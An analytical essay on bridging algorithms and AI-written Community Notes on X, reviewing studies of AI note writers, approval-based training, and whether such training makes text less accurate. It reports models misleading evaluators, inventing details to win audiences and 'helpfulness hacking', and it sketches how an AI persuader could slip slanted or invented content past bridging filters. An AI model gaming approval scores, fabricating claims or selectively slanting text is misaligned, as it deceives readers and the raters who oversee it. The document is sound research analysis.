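Bridging can also favour topics on which there is little disagreement. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) explored its effects using a dataset of 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could improve the quality of websites among the top-ranked links, but could also push down links on controversial topics. The links already existed, so this would happen even if nobody was trying to exploit the ranking.

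If an immigration article had 45% approval on each side and a cake recipe had 90% on each side, the article would rank below the recipe, even if nobody could write a fairer article about immigration.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform that wants to preserve representation across topics may need to take topic into account in its ranking. It could, for example, reserve some places for immigration and fill them with the articles that bridge best on that topic. A fair article on immigration would then no longer have to compete with articles about cakes. But someone would have to define the topics and decide how many places each gets, and bridging was attractive partly because it needed no editors.

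Community Notes' core model applies the same basic threshold to notes about immigration as to notes about cakes, though it doesn't rank them against each other. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries which found that the system systematically under-moderates polarizing content around elections. A lower threshold for election notes would get more of them displayed, but it would also admit more notes that only one side supports.

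Another remedy is to require representation as well as approval. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) does this for comments collected with Remesh, a consultation tool. Its condition, called justified representation, requires that if a large enough group agrees on some comment, at least one member of that group approves of at least one selected comment. On two of the questions tested, imposing this condition reduced the diverse-approval score of the selected comments by only about 5% and 2%. Ranking by diverse approval alone had failed to meet the condition on one of those questions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) found that on controversial questions, bridging represented participants better than engagement ranking did, but typically not as well as methods with a representation requirement. Such a requirement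 protects views that would otherwise disappear from the list, but it doesn't make the selected comments more accurate.

### Whether less division is the right goal

A score could measure division perfectly and still be a bad thing to optimize. Clyde (2022) makes this case against an early version of Ovadya's proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. He agrees that engagement-based ranking is bad for democracy but doubts that any single metric can support democracy.

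Clyde starts with mini-publics, in which a statistically diverse group of citizens spends a few days discussing a political issue with a moderator and experts. These meetings often reduce polarization, but he thinks their democratic value lies in participants leaving with opinions they can endorse on reflection. An algorithm that promotes bridging posts is meant to get the same result without the discussion, and its users never learn how it chose the posts. He thinks nudging citizens towards consensus could interfere with the processes a democracy needs to find the best way forward.

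He worries most about over-optimization. A system that pushed hard enough to reduce division could soften debate and silence some views. He asks whether climate campaigners should tone down their warnings, and argues that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward".

In his reply, Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging might stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism, and notes that some of Clyde's criticism may not apply to the later version of the proposal. He calls for research into how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict, and thinks the difference may be visible in how users interact. He also wants the public to help set the goals, through bodies like citizens' assemblies that hear from experts and interested parties. Finally, he argues that no ranking is neutral. Even a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, so it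 makes little sense to compare bridging with having no influence at all.

Ovadya and Thorburn's later account weakens part of the objection. They define diverse approval as requiring a positive reaction but not agreement. A climate campaigner could therefore score well with opponents who think the warning is fair but reject the policy. But if opponents resent the warning itself, the campaigner will score badly even if the warning is accurate. Clyde's example still applies in that case. Milli and colleagues' findings also give his worry some support, although they concern controversial topics rather than particular viewpoints.

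The disagreement is largely about whether a platform can reduce destructive conflict without reducing other conflict. Ovadya's answer depends on a signal that distinguishes the two kinds, and any such signal taken from user behaviour would be another proxy that writers could learn to satisfy. A citizens' assembly could make the choice of goal more legitimate, but it would still need a score that measured that goal.

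## Can language models write text that opposed groups both approve?

Language models can write notes that both political camps approve of, and they now write a large share of the notes X displays. Developers built the systems below to write helpful notes, with no hidden aim, so the results show how well an honest writer can do. A persuader would have to do about as well while also promoting the immigration bill.

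### Supernotes

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found in *Supernotes* that X showed no note on 91% of the posts where someone had proposed one. They suspected that many of the failed notes sounded too partisan, and that useful facts were often scattered across several notes. Their system therefore combines existing notes into a new one that people on both sides should like. It builds on earlier work in which language models wrote consensus statements for groups. That work also led to Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

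One of their examples is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. The first note cited a Supreme Court ruling against his earlier attempt to cancel student loans. The second note's writer insisted that Biden would not do it. The third note linked to his administration's plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. According to the combined version, Biden cannot cancel the debt on his own authority, but his administration is working to remove it from credit reports. Biden's critics and supporters each get a fact they would want included.

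To produce such a note, the system first has GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 100 drafts. Each prompt contains the post, a varying selection of the existing notes with their ratings and comment tags, and an instruction to write something that a diverse set of raters will find compelling. The system leaves out notes that already have a verdict, so none of the notes in the prompts have passed yet.

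A simulated jury then rates the drafts. De and colleagues trained a neural network on 2.1 million past ratings to predict how a given person would rate a given note. The network receives numerical summaries of the post and the draft. Its only information about the rater is two numbers that Community Notes has already estimated, the rater's factor and intercept. For each draft, the system picks a random set of real contributors and predicts their ratings.

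For each juror, the network estimates the probability of a "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" verdict. The system then draws each juror's verdict at random according to these probabilities. If every juror has a 60% chance of choosing "helpful" and a 40% chance of choosing "not helpful", about 60% of the jury approves the draft. Recording each juror's most likely verdict instead would make approval look unanimous.

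The predicted ratings then go through the Community Notes formula, with the raters' positions held fixed, which gives each draft a predicted bridging score.

Finally, a language model rejects drafts with biased wording or speculation, and simpler checks remove drafts that are too long or contain links not found in the existing notes. Broken links, a few of them invented by the model, caused the most rejections, at 8%. The remaining draft with the highest predicted score becomes the Supernote.

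De and colleagues checked the jury against real ratings of notes that it had not seen in training. It identified the highest-scoring note on a post 70% of the time, almost twice as often as guessing would. It was right 76% of the time when a post had two notes and 49% of the time when it had more than three. But people wrote those notes, and a jury that predicts the notes' scores fairly well could be less reliable on drafts selected because it scored them highly.

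### The test on human raters

The main experiment used 100 posts and 42 paid American participants, split equally between left and right. Each participant saw 12 posts, each with its Supernote and its best existing note, without knowing which was which. They chose the Supernote as more helpful 75.2% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the Supernotes 0.76 on average and the existing notes 0.58.

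These averages don't show whether both sides approved, so De and colleagues also asked the participants to rate ten polarizing political notes. They used those ratings to place the participants along the main line of disagreement and calculate bridging scores. The Supernotes had an average bridging score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes, so the improvement did not come only from pleasing one side.

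The average Supernote would still have missed X's threshold of 0.40, although the experiment included only posts for which the jury had predicted a score above that threshold. Some shortfall is normal when a system picks the highest of many imperfect predictions. The penalty on notes with few ratings may also explain part of the shortfall, since each Supernote had only about five ratings.

The choice of posts also helped the Supernotes. De and colleagues used only posts where no existing note had passed by one hour after the third note appeared, and where the jury predicted that the Supernote would beat the best existing note. A real system would apply a similar rule before publishing, so 75.2% is a reasonable estimate of how often people would prefer a Supernote when the system predicts they will, but not of how often they would across all posts.

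A second experiment tested how much the jury contributed. Twenty participants compared Supernotes with random drafts from the same system and preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time. The best of 100 drafts would beat a random one almost every time if the jury never made a mistake and all readers had the same taste, but tastes vary and drafts from one model are probably quite similar. Much of the Supernotes' advantage over existing notes may therefore come from combining those notes' facts, with the jury adding a smaller improvement.

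GPT-4o-mini was not among the strongest models even in 2024, and the system could not look up new sources or see images. A current model would probably write better drafts. The jury may not improve as much, because its accuracy depends on how predictable raters are.

### Using the score as a training reward

Supernotes leaves the model that writes the drafts unchanged, so it needs another hundred drafts for the next post, most of them no better than before. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model, making outputs that receive a high reward more likely. Suppose a model writes three drafts with predicted bridging scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In a common version of the method, the developer adjusts the model to make drafts like the third more likely and drafts like the first less likely. After many thousands of posts, the model may write a draft like the third on its first attempt.

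Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It adapts the standard technique of training models on human preferences, which often come from a small group of paid labellers choosing between pairs of answers. In RLCF, the reward is the bridging score calculated from simulated ratings. The simulated jury in Supernotes already produces such a score, so RLCF mainly adds the training.

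Li and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for the predicted score would quickly settle into a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding it for new styles and framings. Blandness could also hinder a persuader, since inoffensive text may contain nothing that would change a reader's mind. Li and colleagues list helpfulness hacking, in which polish and apparent neutrality replace accuracy, as a separate risk.

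The people who run Community Notes have shown interest in this kind of training. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman described "continuous learning from community feedback" as a way to make models smarter. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, recalls the programme's leaders telling her that the signal was very useful for training Grok, the AI model family offered on X. The example was environmental policy, where one side talks about climate justice and the other about a biblical duty to care for creation. Grok could learn to write something that both sides relate to. Tang's account is second-hand, but a persuader would want the skill it describes.

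The closest thing to a published RLCF system is the Community Writer, run by X's Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. It says the training used information about what people had previously found helpful but doesn't specify the reward, so CN Grok may have learned from the bridging score, from individual ratings or from examples of successful notes.

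The Community Writer also discards most of what it drafts. For each post, it takes up to three drafts from each writing model and keeps each model's best one. It then uses several filters to decide whether to submit them. One filter, another specially trained Grok model, predicts whether a note will reach helpful status. A different filter compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.

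In June 2026, the largest stream of candidates contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer considered 116,649 of them promising, drafted notes on 76,787, submitted notes on 8,981, and had a note rated helpful on 946. It therefore submitted notes on about one in nine of the posts it drafted notes for, and about one in nine of those posts got a note rated helpful. Miller and colleagues evaluate the system as a whole, so it is impossible to tell how much CN Grok's training contributed compared with the choice of posts and the filters.

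After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and may delete the note after only three ratings if it looks likely to fail. It can do this because AI writers with a good enough record can see ratings as they arrive, grouped into three bins by the raters' viewpoint. An AI persuader that had earned the same access could see which camp was objecting without waiting 48 hours for the public data.

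X also gives AI writers a strong incentive to pursue high scores by tying the number of notes they can submit each day to their hit rate. The hit rate is a writer's helpful notes minus rejected notes, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, but one with 20% can submit 500. Doubling the hit rate thus allows about twenty times as many successful notes. The same limits apply whether a writer wants to inform people or steer them.

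### A field study on X

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tested an AI writer on the platform itself between November 2025 and January 2026. They had one model search the web and X for evidence, and another decide whether a note was needed and, if so, write it. They asked for sources from across the political spectrum. Unlike Supernotes, the writer had no access to existing notes, so it had to find its own facts.

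It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. In total, 42,521 contributors gave 108,169 ratings. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell which ones they were. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful" in each group.

| Raters' position | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
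| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups approved more of the AI notes, but the gap between left and right was wider on those notes, at 6.4 percentage points compared with 0.6. Notes can still get a high bridging score despite such a gap if average approval is high enough.

Li and Bakker then estimated the AI advantage while allowing for differences between individual notes and raters. Centrist raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 scale. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. The fitted curve implies an advantage of about 0.10 for a rater at -0.5 but only 0.01 for one at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55, it implies raters preferred the human notes, though such a simple curve may be inaccurate near the ends.

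Raters' tags give some idea of what they liked. On posts that had both kinds of note, raters credited the note with good sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings for AI notes and 51.2% for human notes. They called the note argumentative or biased in 15.4% of unfavourable ratings for AI notes and 22.3% for human notes. This fits earlier studies, reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues, in which neutral notes got better ratings than emotional ones.

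AI notes cited Reuters almost five times as often as human notes did, and cited posts on X less than a quarter as often. This might explain some of the weaker support on the right, if those raters trust mainstream outlets less, but this is a guess. When Li and Bakker controlled for the features they could measure, including length, number of links, reading difficulty and toxicity, the AI notes' overall advantage fell only from 0.104 to 0.088.

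Raters tagged the note as unnecessary in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

### Better ratings, fewer notes on display

Despite their better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The AI notes were also rejected less often, at 1.12% compared with 4.13%, so more of them remained undecided.

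Timing probably explains much of this. X lets an AI writer see a post only after enough users have flagged it, whereas a person can write a note immediately. On posts that received both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and a penalty in the scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings.

The difference disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings, where 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes reached helpful status. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

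To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. With these ratings, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have reached helpful status, but that difference was not significant. Both shares were low because each note now had so few ratings. The method controls for who rated the notes but not for the order in which they read them. Someone who learns the key fact from an early human note may find a later AI note more convincing, or redundant.

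The advantage in official scores is less certain. AI notes scored higher than human notes on the same post in 52.3% of pairings, or 46.4% when each post counts equally. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from a tie, and the timing problem affects both. The safest reading is that a fairly simple AI system did about as well as people at winning broad approval, and perhaps slightly better. Raters were judging helpfulness, so these results don't show that they found the AI notes more accurate.

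### What human feedback added

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. Grok can therefore use direct feedback about what readers object to, whereas Supernotes could only infer it from old ratings and tags. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes published up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

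About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of proposed edits to the text, its highest rates, but only 1.2% of suggestions based on moral or personal values. About 5% of suggestions objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, and Grok adopted few of these.

On average, the final version of a note scored higher than the first, and notes with seven or more versions improved the most. However, scores often fell from one version to the next before rising again.

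The study compared types of feedback across 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Revisions that drew on a challenge to a claim gained about 0.085 more than others. The gains were similar for edits to the text and for comments on whether a note was needed. Adding context or criticizing sources had a positive but uncertain effect. Suggestions from very active raters were associated with slightly larger improvements, and suggestions from people at the political extremes with slightly smaller ones.

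These are correlations from a small sample. Notes with low initial scores improved much more than others, partly because they had more room to improve, and perhaps also because some happened to get harsh first raters. People who comment on a note may also rate the next version more generously if they see their suggestion in it.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main obstacle seems to have been a lack of ratings. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions, while the typical AI note had 12 and the typical human note had 23. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision needed a largely new set of raters.

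The raters were also more politically polarized than those on ordinary notes, and 76.5% of the posts had attracted no other kind of note. These posts may have been harder or less interesting. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence on whether feedback makes the writing worse, and the improvement between versions suggests that it does not. A persuader that revised its text in public would face the same shortage of raters, but it could read objections from both camps and use them in texts elsewhere.

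### How much AI writes now

AI writers have been able to submit notes on X since September 2025. An early count in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that in the first seven months, AI wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that reached helpful status. By May 2026, eight AI contributors had written half of the notes on display, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

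| Period | Which AI writers | Share of proposed notes | Share of displayed or helpful notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | all | 0.2% | not given | R Street Institute |
| March 2026 | all | 12.7% | not given | R Street Institute |
| 1–21 May 2026 | eight contributors | not given | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

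The June figures leave out collaborative notes and every other AI writer, so AI's total share was higher than 52%. By June, at least, the company that runs the platform held most of the power over notes. Indicator describes that power as passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but some of the eight contributors it counted may have been Community Writer accounts, since the Community Writer uses several.

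R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Human notes did better in the field study, but the two results aren't directly comparable because R Street's AI and human notes covered different kinds of posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including obscure posts that few raters will see. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes succeeded 18.02% of the time, about twice R Street's figure for human notes in general. A large part of AI's apparent lead on X probably comes from which posts it writes about.

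AI has added many notes that would not otherwise exist. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and that 42% of posts with a helpful note in June had no human proposal. AI may also have displaced some human notes. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of helpful notes in September, all other writers were producing about 11% fewer than a year earlier. People were still essential for some posts, since 30% of those with a helpful note had no AI proposal. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that too many AI notes could overload the raters, and the Community Writer's filters are partly an attempt to avoid this. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings in June but made up more than half of the helpful notes.

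Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes, but others can check the data behind their main figures, and Indicator's separate count in May was similar. They have also published the system's code and prompts, which, as they describe them, contain no instruction to favour a political cause. But a model could have picked up a slant in training that would not show in the prompts. Even a slight slant in the Community Writer would now reach more readers than one in any other writer's notes, because its notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes on X in June.

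## Does writing for approval make text less accurate?

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that a language model rewarded for high helpfulness scores could become very good at writing notes that sound persuasive and neutral but are wrong. They expect this helpfulness hacking to grow as models improve, because a stronger model can assemble an impressive set of sources for almost any claim, and its errors will be harder for raters to spot.

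The warning depends on rated helpfulness being imperfectly correlated with accuracy, which is almost certainly true but isn't enough to make text less accurate. As the example of the thousand drafts showed, selecting for an imperfect score can still improve quality. It does harm only if the other traits that win approval reduce quality. For example, training on approval will teach a model to make up details if they make notes more convincing, but to avoid them if raters usually catch them.

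### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the version the majority chose. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict what the personas had thought of each version.

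GPT-4o then compared the models' messages about new items with the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found a problem, before and after training with the second variant.

| Task | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
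| Elections | populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media | disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media | encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, the largest of which is 189%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts. In absolute terms, that is about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate, and El and Zou don't explain why.

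The gains in approval were also modest. Qwen's trained version won 57.5% of the votes against its untrained version on social media posts, and most of the other gains were smaller. With the simpler variant of the training, Qwen's sales pitches won almost no extra votes, but its rate of misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the inaccuracy may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than the reason the messages won.

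El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so at least the gain in approval was not limited to the simulated audience.

Two of the paper's examples show how far this experiment is from bridging. In one, a trained model's campaign statement attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A majority of personas could reward that line even if it repelled the rest, but under bridging it would lose the candidate nearly all support on the left. In the other, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Neither political camp has a reason to object to silicone. The personas saw only the two pitches, without the product description, so they could not have known that the material was made up, whereas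 raters on Community Notes can at least open a note's links.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured accuracy in conversations that 76,977 British adults each had with one of 19 language models. Most of the models were trying to change the person's mind on a political issue. One of the study's methods resembles the simulated jury in Supernotes. A model trained on earlier conversations predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

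With open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. By contrast, training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, with no significant change in persuasion.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

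But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion, but inaccurate claims added no predictive power after controlling for the total. The most likely explanation is that when a model has to produce many facts quickly, it gets more of them wrong.

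Community Notes limits each note to 280 characters, which leaves little room for this kind of error. The AI notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* averaged 36 words, enough for two or three claims. The reward also differs, because Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their effect on opinion, whereas a rater can call a note helpful without changing their mind.

### A result that did not hold up

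An earlier experiment seemed to provide the clearest evidence that models learn to fool the people who judge them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that RLCF adapts. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

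Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved correctness. In one version of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Wen and colleagues found that the models trained on this task had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, which is very close to what Li and colleagues fear.

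In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the experiment. The code cut off parts of the models' inputs, so a model often lacked the text it needed to find the right answer and could improve its reward only by becoming more convincing. When they reran one version of the question task with a newer model and the bugs fixed, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They did not rerun the programming task, although about 35% of its prompts had also been cut off. They say they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

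The reversal suggests that the effect of approval training depends partly on whether the writer can find the truth. An AI writer that searches the web and reads its sources is closer to the corrected experiment, while one that has to argue from whatever is in its prompt is closer to the broken experiment.

A model also gets little reward for being right when its judges are weak. Even before training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of questions with two possible answers, where guessing would have been wrong on 50%.

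### How accurate are the notes that pass?

Community Notes raters seem to do better than that, judging by an audit of health notes. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared 634 notes that had reached helpful status with 634 that raters had rejected. They had GPT-4.1 check whether each note's sources were relevant and whether the note represented them faithfully. Of the helpful notes, 75.2% passed both checks, versus 44.3% of the rejected notes.

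The correlation between a note's verdict and its faithfulness was about 0.3 in this sample, which gives a rough measure of the imperfect link that Li and colleagues worry about. A quarter of the approved notes failed the audit, while nearly half of the rejected ones passed it. A writer could therefore gain a good deal of approval without improving accuracy, and greater accuracy might not bring approval.

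About 11% of the helpful notes cited irrelevant sources, and another 14% cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes that misrepresented their sources and found claims the source did not support, distorted or selective readings, and conclusions broader than the evidence allowed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That is plausible, but their audit does not measure fluency, and there are simpler explanations. Raters may not open the links, or may already know the post is false. For example, one post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. A note on it reached helpful status, though it linked to a page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines. The note failed the audit because of this source, but it was presumably right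 to dispute the post.

The audit also can't show how much of the difference comes from bridging, because a note that both sides dislike would lose an ordinary vote too. And the comparison leaves out the 87.9% of health notes that never receive a verdict, so it covers only clear successes and clear failures.

Other evidence suggests, though less directly, that the system favours accurate notes. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) reports that raters reward notes for citing unbiased sources. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which contributors and professional fact-checkers largely agreed about which posts were misleading. They also cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election never went on display. About 90% of all notes never go on display, so accurate election notes may have done better than average,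 perhaps partly because they were on busier posts.

*Fact-check?* examined posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Posts that Grok judged inaccurate had a displayed note 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% for posts it judged accurate. Because the two groups were nearly equal in size and X displays only notes that call a post misleading, about one in five of the displayed notes criticized a post that Grok judged accurate.

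Many of these disagreements may be Grok's mistakes. Perplexity, another AI system, agreed with 84.2% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, and Grok's mistakes had no effect on which posts got notes, the figures above would imply that notes appeared on about 8.7% of inaccurate posts and 0.3% of accurate ones. Professional fact-checkers would not settle every case either. In a study that *Fact-check?* cites, fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3% of posts, and an earlier version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9%.

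A false post can carry a false note, so this comparison is better evidence of whether notes appear on the right posts than of whether the notes are accurate. A version of Grok may also have written some of the notes, and it could miss the same errors as the Grok that judged the posts.

### Notes written by AI

Wu and colleagues also had 15 language models write notes for the posts in their audit. The models searched the web, using only material that had been available to the human writer. The table shows the percentage of notes that passed the audit, separately for posts whose human note had reached helpful status and posts whose human note had been rejected.

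| Writer | Posts with a helpful human note | Posts with a rejected human note |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| o3 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The best models were far more faithful to their sources than people were. Small models did worse than people on the first group of posts, and El and Zou's experiment used models of about that size. GPT-4.1 was the judge, so its own result is somewhat suspect, and it may also have favoured the style of other language models. But when human annotators compared 100 pairs of notes, weighing accuracy along with qualities such as neutrality, they preferred o3's note to the human one 87% of the time.

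The evidence from the field study on X is more mixed. Li and Bakker matched the websites cited in the notes with published reliability ratings. On a 0-to-5 scale of factual reporting, the AI notes' sources scored 3.48 and the human notes' sources scored 3.21. However, the ratings covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. The largest unrated sites were social media platforms, which made up 29% of the unrated links in AI notes and 42% in human notes.

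Raters found the AI notes better than the human notes mostly in sourcing and neutral tone, which are the qualities a helpfulness hacker would imitate. Among ratings that expressed some criticism, 24.0% called the AI note incorrect, compared with 22.6% for the human note, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI notes received less criticism overall, so they probably also received fewer complaints about errors.

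None of these notes came from a writer trained on the bridging score. The health audit used human notes from before X admitted AI writers. Those writers wanted approval but had no simulated raters to help them get it. Wu and colleagues' models received instructions and evidence but no reward from raters. Li and Bakker came slightly closer to optimizing for approval, since they asked for sources from across the political spectrum and filtered against opinionated wording. The most useful audit would cover X's own Community Writer, which selects drafts by their predicted success. Fact-checkers could compare its submitted notes with the drafts it discarded to see whether selection made the notes more or less accurate.

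### What a second audience changes

Bridging adds readers who look for mistakes, but mainly for mistakes that favour the other side. Suppose a writer has three versions of a note about the immigration bill. The first is accurate. The second exaggerates the bill's benefits in a way that greens like and blues resent. The third is balanced but includes an invented statistic that makes it look better researched and doesn't bother either side. The table uses the simplified score from the earlier examples, without the penalty, so a note needs 0.40 to pass.

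| Version | Greens who approve | Blues who approve | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85% | 85% | 0.45 |
| Partisan exaggeration | 95% | 55% | 0.35 |
| Invented statistic | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |

A writer rewarded only by greens would learn to exaggerate. Under the bridging score, the writer would learn to avoid exaggeration but also to invent statistics. Bridging thus protects against errors like the attack on the "radical progressive left", but not against ones like the silicone watch case or falsehoods that both camps already believe.

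Links could change the result. If 6% of the raters who would have approved the third version check its source, find no such statistic and vote against the note, approval falls to just under 85% on each side, and the invention no longer helps. If 12% do so, the note fails. A small number of careful raters could therefore remove the benefit of inventing a statistic, provided they are spread across both camps. In the health audit, one in seven helpful notes misrepresented a relevant source, which suggests that there often aren't enough of these raters.

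Models trained on the bridging score would probably make fewer partisan errors than models trained to please one audience. Whether they would make more errors of other kinds depends on how often raters check sources and how easily the models can find a true statement that works as well as an invented one. The best models can usually find one on health topics, but the pressure to invent claims is probably greater on breaking news, where there may be no reliable source yet.

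A persuader who wants the immigration bill to pass has further reasons to avoid falsehoods. A false claim gives blues a reason to vote against the note, and if raters discover it after the note appears, the note may lose its status. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment also suggests that inventing facts would not make the text more persuasive. With enough true facts to choose from, a capable persuader could pass any accuracy audit and still leave out the facts that weaken its case.

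## How could messages approved by both sides still favour one goal?

A bridging algorithm scores each note separately and does not measure whether one author's notes together push in one direction. It also cannot account for notes the author chose not to submit, so a persuader can select which messages raters get to approve or reject.

Suppose there are ten facts about the immigration bill, five that make it look good and five that make it look bad. If 85% of greens and 85% of blues would call each one helpful, all ten would pass. But if a persuader publishes only the five favourable facts, readers get a one-sided picture of the bill even though no rater has made a mistake.

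### How much slant gets through

An AI persuader could select among drafts in the same way. The earlier example of a persuader with 1,000 drafts assumed that slant had no effect on approval, but the table adds cases where drafts that push harder tend to get less approval. In each case, the persuader uses a simulated jury to find the 100 drafts that both camps are most likely to approve, then publishes the one that pushes readers furthest towards the bill. Approval and push both follow bell curves, and the table gives push in standard deviations from the average draft.

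| Correlation between push and approval | Average push of the 100 approved drafts | Push of the published draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| -0.5 | -0.9 | 1.3 |
| -0.8 | -1.4 | 0.2 |

Without the approval requirement, the published draft would again be at about 3.2.

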